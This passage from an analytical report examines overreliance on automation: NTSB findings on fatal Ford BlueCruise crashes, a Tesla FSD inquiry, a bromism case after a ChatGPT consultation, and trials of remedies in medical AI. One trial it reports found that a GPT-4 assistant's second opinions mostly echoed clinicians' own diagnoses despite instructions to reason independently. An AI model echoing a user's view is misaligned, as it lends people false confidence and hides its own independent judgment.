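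There is no sign in the claims that these systems made cars much more dangerous either, which is somewhat surprising given how distracted the Volvo drivers were. Perhaps the steering and braking prevented about as many crashes as the inattention caused, or perhaps people used the systems too little for either effect to show. The cars are also old, and drivers may behave differently in cars that let them take both hands off the wheel. An average over thousands of claims can't separate these possibilities or show what any driver expected the car to do before it crashed.

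## Investigations of crashes and injuries

Crash investigators can sometimes find out both where a driver was looking and what the car's sensors had detected, which insurance claims don't record. But they can do this only for a small number of crashes, most of them serious.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, examined two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. It published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both crashes, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collision.

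### San Antonio and Philadelphia

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. An old Honda was stopped in the centre lane, probably with some of its lights on. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. Another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver, whose blood alcohol was roughly four times the Texas legal limit. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped.

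At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford at about 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the speed limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, and both other drivers died.

Alcohol, phone use and speed probably all contributed to the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Two seconds before the crash, the car's camera recorded her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. The Elantra was potentially visible from at least 524 feet away, which gave her about five seconds to respond at 71 mph, compared with 7.9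 seconds at 45 mph. Another car swerved around the Elantra just before the crash and may have blocked her view for part of that time. She told police that her car was in "auto drive" mode and that she had been driving no faster than 64 mph.

### The 65 mph rule

Ford designed BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving, so this limit applies to a car that has broken down in the lane but not to one that brakes to a halt while the sensors are tracking it.

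Ford told the NTSB that it had chosen this design because of false alarms. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The concern is reasonable, because drivers pass far more signs and bridges than cars stopped in a motorway lane. If a car passed 10,000 roadside structures for every stopped vehicle in its path, and mistook one structure in 1,000 for a vehicle, it would brake unnecessarily ten times for every stopped vehicle it encountered.

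Above 65 mph, a car using BlueCruise does not slow for stationary vehicles. This cut-off affects ordinary motorway driving, since BlueCruise works hands-free up to 80 mph and a driver keeping to the 70 mph limit in San Antonio would have been above it. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but it did not mention the cut-off.

The Mach-E also has automatic emergency braking, a separate system without that cut-off. According to the manual, it can detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car can reach, though it may work less well at night. Ford's representatives, however, told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of these systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. The NTSB called the manual's information somewhat conflicting, and found it unclear whether anyone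 should have expected the emergency braking to work in these crashes.

Buyers could not have learned this from safety ratings either. The Mach-E did well in emergency-braking tests by three organisations, but none of them tested it against a stopped car at more than about 50 mph. From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least start braking for one at up to about 90 mph, including at night.

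### What the sensors detected

Only the Philadelphia car recorded what its sensors detected. Two seconds before impact, the sensors were tracking a moving vehicle, probably the one that had just swerved. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the system registered no vehicle ahead, although the Elantra was less than 200 feet away. At 0.4 seconds, it registered a stationary vehicle at 49 feet with a confidence of 0 out of 5. Emergency braking required a confidence of 5. The system requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second, and the NTSB could not tell whether the driver received it.

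The 65 mph rule may have made no difference in Philadelphia, because cruise control could hardly have braked for a car that the sensors did not detect until the last half-second. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored detection data recorded nothing about the crash, so nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda and ignored it because of the rule, or never detected it.

The NTSB did not mention the rule in its statement of probable cause for either crash. It blamed both crashes mainly on drivers who failed to respond because they were distracted and relied too much on the automation, and it blamed the Philadelphia crash on alcohol as well. In San Antonio, it listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's allowing BlueCruise to run so far above the speed limit. The rule's existence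 and its omission from the manual are well established, but it is not established that either caused a death.

### A monitor that rated the driver attentive

BlueCruise monitors drivers with a camera on the steering column and alerts them when they have looked away from the road for five seconds. The San Antonio driver got two such alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He told police he had been following directions to a charging station, which the car displayed on its centre screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and back at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

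The driver later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, but the NTSB estimated that he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. He was looking at the road for one second out of five, yet the monitor rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Its five-second timer restarted whenever it detected a glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds.

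In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators then sat a man in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The monitor classified him as looking through the windscreen every time, because its camera could not detect anything between the wheel and the windscreen.

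These weaknesses make it harder for drivers to judge their own attention. A driver who hears no alert may reasonably conclude that he is watching the road well enough. The rule about 0.2-second glances is as simple as the 65 mph rule, but a driver is even less likely to discover it, because when the timer restarts too easily, he just doesn't hear an alert.

### What hid the limit

The 65 mph rule can be stated in one sentence, and Ford's engineers chose the number themselves, but the manual omitted it. The system's complexity does not excuse this failure to tell drivers about the rule.

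Complexity helps to explain why Ford wanted the rule. Its camera and radar could not distinguish stopped cars from bridges reliably enough at long range. The same uncertainty applies below 65 mph, where cruise control can brake for a stationary vehicle but does so only if the system identifies it as a hazard with enough confidence. That confidence depends on speed, darkness, what nearby vehicles are doing and the shape of the road. The manual could have stated the 65 mph rule exactly, but for lower speeds it could accurately have said only that the car might not stop. Even with the manual, the sensor data and Ford's engineers to consult, the NTSB could not say how the emergency braking should have performed.

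It is doubtful that disclosure would have saved anyone. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. It pointed out that the San Antonio driver had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown in conversation with Ford that he knew the system. But he would have learned the 65 mph rule from that driving only if he had come up behind a stationary car at high speed and noticed that BlueCruise did not slow down. The NTSB's conclusion about the Philadelphia crash is hard to reconcile with its own report, in which it says it could not determine how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise.

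The stronger reason for doubt is that neither driver was watching the road properly. A driver who knows the system's limit still has to see the stopped car. Some drivers on Volvo's test track hit the obstacle even though researchers had told them about a very similar limit. A clear warning about stationary vehicles might have made the San Antonio driver less willing to study a map at 75 mph, but it probably would have done little to help the other driver, who was drunk and had a phone in her hand.

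### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving warns drivers in time when the car cannot detect its surroundings well. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system.

The inquiry began in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), NHTSA estimated that the inquiry covered 2.4 million cars. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall, and the number of cars rose to about 3.2 million. NHTSA (2026) said it would concentrate on the "degradation detection system", the software supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert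 the driver in time to respond.

Tesla introduced that software when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, according to Just Auto. By the time of the upgrade, NHTSA had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to the problem and was examining six more. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency found that the system had not detected the poor visibility, or had not alerted the driver until just before impact. In several of the crashes, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

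Based on its own analysis, Tesla said that a software update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. NHTSA was not persuaded that updates had fixed the problem, and found failures both before and after them. Its findings are preliminary, and it has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

On 2 July 2026, the agency asked Tesla for more information in a letter headed *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American site Electrek, the letter contained 24 requests and gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. One was about an internal Tesla document whose title, in the Chinese version, means "radar saves us". Others were reportedly about 15 marketing claims and a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. The document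 might show that Tesla's engineers knew of a weakness in the cameras, but its title alone does not establish that.

The inquiry was still open in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it. NHTSA can close it without finding a defect or seek a recall.

If the agency's concerns are right, drivers will find this limit harder to deal with than the 65 mph rule. A maker can easily tell them that glare and fog may blind the cameras, but drivers also need to know when this is happening, and they cannot see the cameras' view. A driver wearing sunglasses may clearly see a car that the software fails to detect because of glare. If no alert comes, the drive feels the same as one in which the cameras are working normally. The claim about complexity is stronger here because the software may not detect that it has reached its limit,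 and then the maker has no way to warn the driver at that moment.

Even so, Tesla's choices affect how much drivers can learn. The company decided to do without radar, and it controls how noticeable alerts are. If it replaced a red alert that made a sound with a silent yellow one, as reported, some drivers may have missed warnings the system gave.

### What drivers said they understood

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide how far Tesla was responsible for what a driver believed about his car. In April 2019, the driver was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

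In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put a third of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so the company owed about $243 million in all.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had led people to overestimate Autopilot through its name and publicity, and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. The driver testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. Tesla replied that he knew he was responsible for driving. He had also been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla maintained that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The company said it would appeal because of legal errors at the trial. In February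 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Both accounts of the driver's understanding could be true. A person can know that he is legally responsible for the car and still expect it to brake for an obstacle, as many of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track did. His testimony is not conclusive, because someone who has caused a death has a reason to emphasise how much he trusted the car. The jury's verdict established Tesla's liability at trial, but not how much of the driver's mistake came from marketing, the system's design or reaching for a phone.

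A crash on 19 June 2026 shows why investigators need the car's data as well as the driver's account. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot. In its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), however, the NTSB found from the car's data that he had turned on Full Self-Driving but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed, and the street's speed limit was 30 mph.

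*Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) reported that these findings suggested the software was not to blame. The findings are preliminary, and a record of the pedal's position cannot show why the driver pressed it. According to The Next Web, his phone contained a search for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggests impatience with the system but does not prove what he was thinking that evening. The data do show that the software did not set the speed of 70 mph in a residential area, although people might have assumed it did from the first account.

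No such data are public yet for a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. A Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not independently confirmed his account, and after Katy it would be unwise to assume that it is true. If it is, the crash raises serious questions about how the system detects hazards and monitors drivers.

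### Injuries involving medical AI

Medical cases are usually harder to reconstruct because there is often no equivalent of a car's data recorder. In August 2025, doctors in Seattle described in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid and began to hallucinate. The doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago and is now rare. The man had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months.

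Blood tests showed an extremely high level of bromide, so the poisoning is well established. ChatGPT's part in it is less certain because the doctors never saw the man's conversation and relied on his account of it. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, an older version, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors thought the answer the man received might have concerned another use, such as cleaning.

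If so, the chatbot may have answered a different question from the one the man meant to ask. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical processes, and an answer saying so could be correct as chemistry but terrible as dietary advice. The man lacked the medical knowledge to notice the difference, much like the people in the British chatbot experiment who left out important symptoms. The mistake does not require a complex system, since a chemistry textbook could also have misled him, although a textbook would not have seemed to be answering his own question.

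Surgical devices raise a different problem, because the patient never sees the software. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of devices including TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. According to Reuters, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury over about three years before the change. After it, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Two patients who had strokes after surgery sued, alleging that the system had misled their surgeons about where the instruments were.

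The injuries and lawsuits are real, but the allegation that AI caused the injuries is unproven. The company that now owns TruDi said there was no credible evidence of a connection. The rise in reports does not prove one, because it could reflect more operations, more careful reporting or other changes to the device. Surgeons also injure patients when operating without a navigation system. To determine whether the software was at fault, investigators would need to know where the screen showed the instrument at the moment of injury, where it actually was, and whether the older version would have made the same error. They would also have to ask the surgeon how accurate he or she had expected the system to be.

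### From single cases to rates and causes

One well-documented case can prove that something is possible. The San Antonio crash shows that a monitor can rate a driver attentive when he has looked at the road for only one second in five. To learn how often this happens, researchers would also need to count the drives that ended safely.

American crash reports are a poor basis for comparing carmakers' crash rates, because some carmakers receive more data about crashes than others. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents and Ford 35, by the NTSB's count. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of Tesla's reports came from this source. Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect crashes and did not transmit whether an airbag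 had gone off.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum that Ford staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Without that post and that call, the crashes might not have entered the database. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not include all the Level 2 crashes in the country. Tesla's figures may also be incomplete, because the company told NHTSA that gaps in its data could have caused it to miss some crashes in poor visibility.

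Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, even if every crash has been counted. Nine crashes in poor visibility would be about one per 1.1 million miles if Full Self-Driving had covered 10 million miles in such conditions, but about one per 111 million if it had covered a billion. The number of cars in the inquiry does not show how far their owners drove through fog or glare with the system on.

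Investigators also see an unusual sample of drivers. The woman who changed lanes in San Antonio became part of the investigation only because another driver then hit the car she had narrowly avoided. Thousands of BlueCruise drivers may have steered around stopped vehicles without anyone recording it. The NTSB has found inattention and overreliance in every crash it has investigated involving a Level 2 system, but attentive drivers avoid many crashes and so are less likely to be investigated. Its findings therefore cannot show what share of all drivers rely on these systems too much.

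Causes are easier to establish when someone can test the alternative. The NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph, and based this on track tests at similar speeds. It had no comparable test of what the driver believed. It never interviewed her, and inferred overreliance on the automation partly from the way she held her phone and from an earlier alert. With that much alcohol in her blood, she might have used her phone and hit the Elantra even in a car without automation. To separate the effect of the automation from that of the alcohol, researchers would have to compare many similar drivers with and without BlueCruise, which an investigation of a single crash cannot do.

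## Trials of remedies

Most proposed remedies try to help the person who supervises a system, for example by explaining its answers, flagging the doubtful ones or keeping the driver's eyes on the road. Others restrict where the system can run, or no longer require the user to supervise it. If users misjudge AI mainly because they can't see how it works, explanations should be among the best remedies.

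### Explanations for lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

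Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some people saw only these, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that most influenced the prediction, a set of similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
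|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation increased the loss in the third column, which would have shrunk if the explanations had helped people spot errors. Written explanations increased it most. People who read them followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

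Written explanations still gave the best overall result, because the AI was right five times out of six. By these figures, they would beat the prediction alone until the AI was wrong about 42% of the time (4.8 ÷ 11.3). A company that looked only at average accuracy would have good reason to add them. But most of the improvement from AI was in judging harmless moles, so it mainly reduced false alarms. That is useful, but missing a melanoma is a much worse mistake than raising a false alarm.

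The written explanations rarely contained made-up details. More often, they cited a real warning sign that was only partly present or hard to see. For example, when the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mismatch between its two halves. A lay person can look at the photograph, see some asymmetry and feel that they have checked the answer. People trusted written explanations more than the other kinds, even when dermatologists had rated the written explanation as poor.

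### Explanations for physicians

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They had to name the disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses. Their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

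That may well be true, but this experiment could hardly have shown otherwise. Physicians were right only one time in nine without help. If they did equally well on the photographs that the AI got wrong, their accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise protects people. The students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether or not it was right.

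Xu and colleagues also report that the people who deferred most to the AI had been the least accurate without it. They counted someone as deferential if that person was correct only on photographs the AI had also got right. But people with poor judgement will often be wrong on the two photographs the AI got wrong, even if they don't defer to it. Someone who is right 60% of the time would miss both in about 16% of cases (0.4²), compared with 4% for someone who is right 80% of the time. Some of the link between low skill and deference therefore comes from how deference was defined.

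Physicians' accuracy improved most with the bare prediction and least with the written explanations, though chance could explain the difference (p = .27). However, the correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and this improvement held even when the AI was wrong. It is closer to what users need than higher average accuracy, since a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague or order a test.

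### When the explanation reveals the flaw

An explanation is most likely to help when it shows that the system is relying on the wrong information. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps.

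The researchers also built models with deliberate biases. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may have prevented none of the drop in accuracy or more than half of it.

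The heat maps gave clinicians enough information to catch the age-based model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, and any doctor knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it conveys. A heat map shows where a model found its evidence but not what that evidence was, so a busy doctor may mistake a coloured patch on the spine for a quirk of the software.

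Broader research on heat maps gives little reason to expect more from them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, people generally became less accurate when they saw the heat map and improved again once they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

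Written reasoning has worked better with specialists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The single diagnosis and the ranked list raised accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

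Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis adopted wrong ones 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. So the reasoning did not make radiologists any better at rejecting errors than the single diagnosis did. It did compare well with the ranked list, whose readers adopted the top diagnosis in at least 63% of the cases where it was wrong. Perhaps a list of five diagnoses seems complete to readers.

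GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%), so some of the benefit came from better advice. The step-by-step format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, although that left fewer cases where AI could make a difference. With about 25 radiologists in each group, the ranking of the formats could easily change in a larger study.

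### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital can also have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before the software shows its own. Zewe reports that the researchers in the skin study see promise in this. They randomly assigned people either to decide first or to see the AI's answer first. People who saw the AI's answer first then looked at the photograph again with that answer hidden.

The order made no clear difference to final accuracy, which differed by half a percentage point among lay people and two points among physicians. Either difference could be chance. Seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, though this was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. Physicians who otherwise resisted the AI's errors may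 therefore be easier to sway if they read a fluent explanation before thinking about the case.

People who record their own judgement before seeing an AI's can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, for example from 40% to about 50% after seeing 60%, and they moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but not when its estimate is badly wrong.

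Another trial found that seeing the AI's opinion first did no harm. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with a customised version of GPT-4 and 70 clinicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources alone. In both orders the AI also wrote a synthesis of its own and the clinician's opinions, and this synthesis may matter more than which opinion came first.

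The AI's second opinions often repeated the clinician's diagnoses, even though the researchers had told it to reason independently. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a comparison of the two sets of diagnoses in 58 cases. When the AI answered after the clinician, its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor who hears her own view repeated may become more confident for no good reason. The obvious solution is to have both answer before either sees the other's diagnosis.

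A doctor who decides before seeing the AI's answer protects her own correct answers but may be slower to accept the AI's correct ones. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites some studies showing that measures meant to force people to think can make automation bias worse. Deciding first makes most sense when the doctor is good at the task and the AI's errors are hard to recognise. It also leaves a record of disagreements, which a hospital can use to find where the tool goes wrong.

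### Confidence signals

Software could try to flag the wrong answers that users can't spot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their 2025 trial of planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw two aids. One was an "anchor", a statement of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and the other was a red, orange or green light rating each recommendation.

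Physicians with the aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, it was about 15 points on each of those. Few other remedies have evidence from a randomized trial that included wrong advice. The trial did not test the anchor and the light separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

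According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

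Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% average 82%, so the light is red. If the last rating were 80%, the average would be 88% and the light would be orange. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% would also give orange. Orange therefore covers everything from fairly doubtful to nearly certain, though the physicians could also see the number.

Averaging protects against one model's odd judgement, but not against a mistake that all three make. Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their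 wrong answers, so using better models may not solve this.

Consulting a second and third model may add little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of about 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging *n* equally reliable judges whose errors have correlation *r* reduces random error as much as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2, independent judges, while three judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The correlation may be lower for medical diagnoses than for forecasts, but agreement among three models is still much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent doctors.

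The trial probably also overstated how well the light would work in a clinic. The researchers planted the errors, so the three models were checking advice they might not have given themselves. A mistake by GPT-5.1 itself would be harder to catch, because GPT-5.1 was one of the three judges and would be rating its own answer. A fairer test would use real errors, as Chanda and colleagues did with dermatologists.

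Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which also makes the signal look more reliable than it would be if errors were rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. Then 89% of red lights mark a real error if half of all recommendations are wrong, but only 30% do if one in 20 is wrong. In the second case, most red lights would be false alarms, and doctors might start to ignore them, as nurses do with sepsis alerts.

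### Training

Training has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 20 hours of instruction did not stop wrong advice from lowering physicians' scores. Drivers whom DeGuzman taught to recognise particular failures took over sooner. But on Volvo's test track, more than a quarter of the drivers who had read or heard about the car's limits still hit an obstacle. People seem to learn a specific cue better than a general warning, which is a problem if the errors have no cue.

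Pilots get a different kind of training, in which the automation fails. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by clinicians and aviation experts, proposes the same for medicine. Clinicians would work through simulated cases in which the AI goes wrong, and would occasionally have the AI taken away without notice to test how well they manage. Pilots in the European Union spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Few hospitals would give doctors that much time for each AI tool, and car owners seem very unlikely to accept anything like it.

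Ong and colleagues also want clinicians to do a minimum amount of work without AI. They cite a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Without the AI, the endoscopists' detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before they started using it. If this is typical, supervisors may become worse at catching a tool's errors the longer they use it, as Bainbridge predicted for operators of chemical plants.

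These proposals are based on an analogy that has limits. An aircraft's automation has known failure modes that an instructor can reproduce in a simulator, but nobody has a list of a language model's failure modes. Practice with a few staged errors could make doctors more careful in general without teaching them where to expect the next error. Teachers are only starting to test such exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students, who heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a chatbot in a custom-built web application.

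### Ratings of driver monitoring

For cars, safety organisations have put more effort into keeping drivers attentive than into teaching them. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they prevent misuse. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. For a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and slow the car to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings. It must not discourage the driver from steering, work above 80 mph, or work with automatic emergency braking switched off.

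The ratings are a useful check on design, but a monitor that rates well may still fail in some situations. IIHS rated BlueCruise in the 2021–24 Ford Mustang Mach-E poor overall, but acceptable for driver monitoring and good for attention reminders. The same system's monitor rated the San Antonio driver attentive while he was mostly looking at a screen. A short test can show that a camera tracks the driver's eyes but miss a rule that restarts the timer after a 0.2-second glance.

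Euro NCAP, Europe's main car-safety rating programme, is stricter about balancing assistance with driver engagement. The July version of its test protocol, *Assisted Driving* (2026), gives each car up to 100 points for how much the system assists and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged. Only the lower score counts. A system with 90 points for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60, so its maker cannot raise that score by improving assistance alone. A further 100 points are available for how the car copes with blocked sensors, sleeping or unresponsive drivers, and imminent collisions.

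Some of Euro NCAP's tests directly address the faults that the NTSB found in BlueCruise. Euro NCAP awards points for detecting repeated short glances away from the road, and it counts the driver as distracted until he has looked back long enough to take in the situation. A 0.2-second glance at the road would hardly be long enough. Phone use is scored separately. Euro NCAP also gives credit to a system that locks the driver out for the rest of the journey after about three distractions in half an hour. This would make it harder for drivers to get into the habit of nudging the wheel at each warning, as the Tesla drivers did.

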